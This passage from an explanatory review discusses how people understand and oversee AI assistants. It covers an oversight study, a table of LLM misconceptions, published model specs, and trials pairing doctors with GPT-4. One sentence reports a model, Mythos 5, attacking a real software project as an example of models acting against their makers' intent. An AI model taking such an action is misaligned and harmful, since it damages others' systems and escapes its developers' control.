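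Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much, but they urge caution. Their pilot with eight people found the opposite difference: 22% of the suggestions accepted by those who learned only how to use the assistant contained mistakes, compared with 11% for the others. In the main study, 67% of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the longer one. Once the researchers accounted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes was no longer statistically significant. So the study gives good reason to doubt that this kind of instruction improves oversight, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

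It was also a hard test for the longer video. The software chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so knowing how the assistant worked couldn't help anyone decide which ones to check. A careful reader could find the mistakes without knowing anything about language models. The result might differ for errors that follow from how a system works, such as outdated answers from an assistant that can't search the web.

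### Six misconceptions as a lesson plan

A teacher explaining language models in general, rather than one product, has to decide which false beliefs to correct. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) proposes a list. Each entry includes the partial truth behind the misconception and a question to ask instead, so teachers can use the list to plan instruction.

| Misconception | What is true about it | Question to ask instead |
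|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Its training begins with predicting the next piece of text | What can it do once it has tools? |
| It gives the average of the internet | It learns patterns from an enormous body of text | Do its answers change with other prompts and settings? |
| It only repeats its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | Is this particular answer a copy? |
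| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting doesn't change the model, but a product may store what people type | Where does the product keep information, and how does it reuse it? |
| Its safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | What changes if developers undo the training but keep the filters? |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Which tasks can it do reliably? |

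The entry on memory is probably the most useful for predicting what an assistant will do. Lin distinguishes what a model learned in training, what is in the current conversation, and what the product stores elsewhere. Suppose a user corrects the spelling of her name and expects the assistant to get it right next week. The assistant will have the correction only if the product has saved it and adds it to the new conversation.

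Other entries would help her less. Whether she calls the system "autocomplete" may affect her opinion of AI more than her predictions about it. And which tasks it does reliably is the question she needed help with in the first place. Lin presents no data, so we don't yet know whether learning to avoid these misconceptions improves anyone's predictions.

### Published statements of intended behaviour

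AI companies also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says one reason was that people should be able to understand and discuss the choices behind a model's behaviour. The Spec covers, for example, how models should follow instructions and resolve conflicts between them. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec is meant for users and the public as well as for OpenAI's training process. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models.

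No study seems to have tested whether reading either document helps people predict what a model will do. Related research has examined what people think a model should do. When OpenAI sought views from people in 19 countries, it showed them selected prompts and responses instead of asking them to read the whole Spec. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) had people compare two short "constitutions" for an assistant. One principle was to give the user helpful, relevant information, which is too general to be much help in predicting an answer.

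More specific rules could help people predict when a model will refuse a request, or whose instructions it will follow when instructions conflict, but they are unlikely to help people predict errors. No company intends its model to invent references, so a doctor can't use a document describing the company's intentions to predict when the model will do so. Models also don't always behave as their makers intend, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Researchers could measure how much these documents help by asking people to predict a model's responses to a set of requests before and after reading one.

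### Knowing something and using it

People may be able to state a fact about a system and still not use it. Everyone in the writing experiment noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, but some apparently accepted faulty ones without correcting them. In interviews, they said they had chosen suggestions that sounded like them or fitted the sentence they were writing. People recall the video's explanation when asked how the assistant works, but when they are stuck mid-sentence they are thinking about the letter.

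With practice, people can get better at a task without learning to explain what they know. In the translation game, the warning signs that players wrote down largely matched the kinds of error the researchers had identified. However, the researchers pooled these notes, so the match doesn't show that each player acted on the signs she named.

Practice also doesn't always teach people much, as the five days with AuPair showed. The translation game may have worked better because it scored every decision against a known right answer, while AuPair's users could judge its choices only by taste. They might dislike a song because they had given AuPair a poor description, it had misjudged the song, or its music library contained nothing better.

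Instruction and practice may work best together. Among people who had the extra lesson on AuPair, those who used its controls more tended to improve their understanding more (a correlation of 0.39). This relationship did not appear among the others (0.01). Kulesza and colleagues therefore doubt that using the controls improved people's models. They think that improving an already fairly sound model may have helped people adjust AuPair. The same pattern could arise if practice taught only people who started with a fairly sound model. With about 30 people in each group, though, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

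Changing how people work with a system may sometimes help more than changing what they believe about it. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and then the AI synthesized the two assessments. Doctors who worked this way reached 82% to 85% accuracy, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. Comparing results across two trials is less reliable than comparing groups within one. But a doctor who has to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt its answer, and she can re-examine the cases where they disagree.
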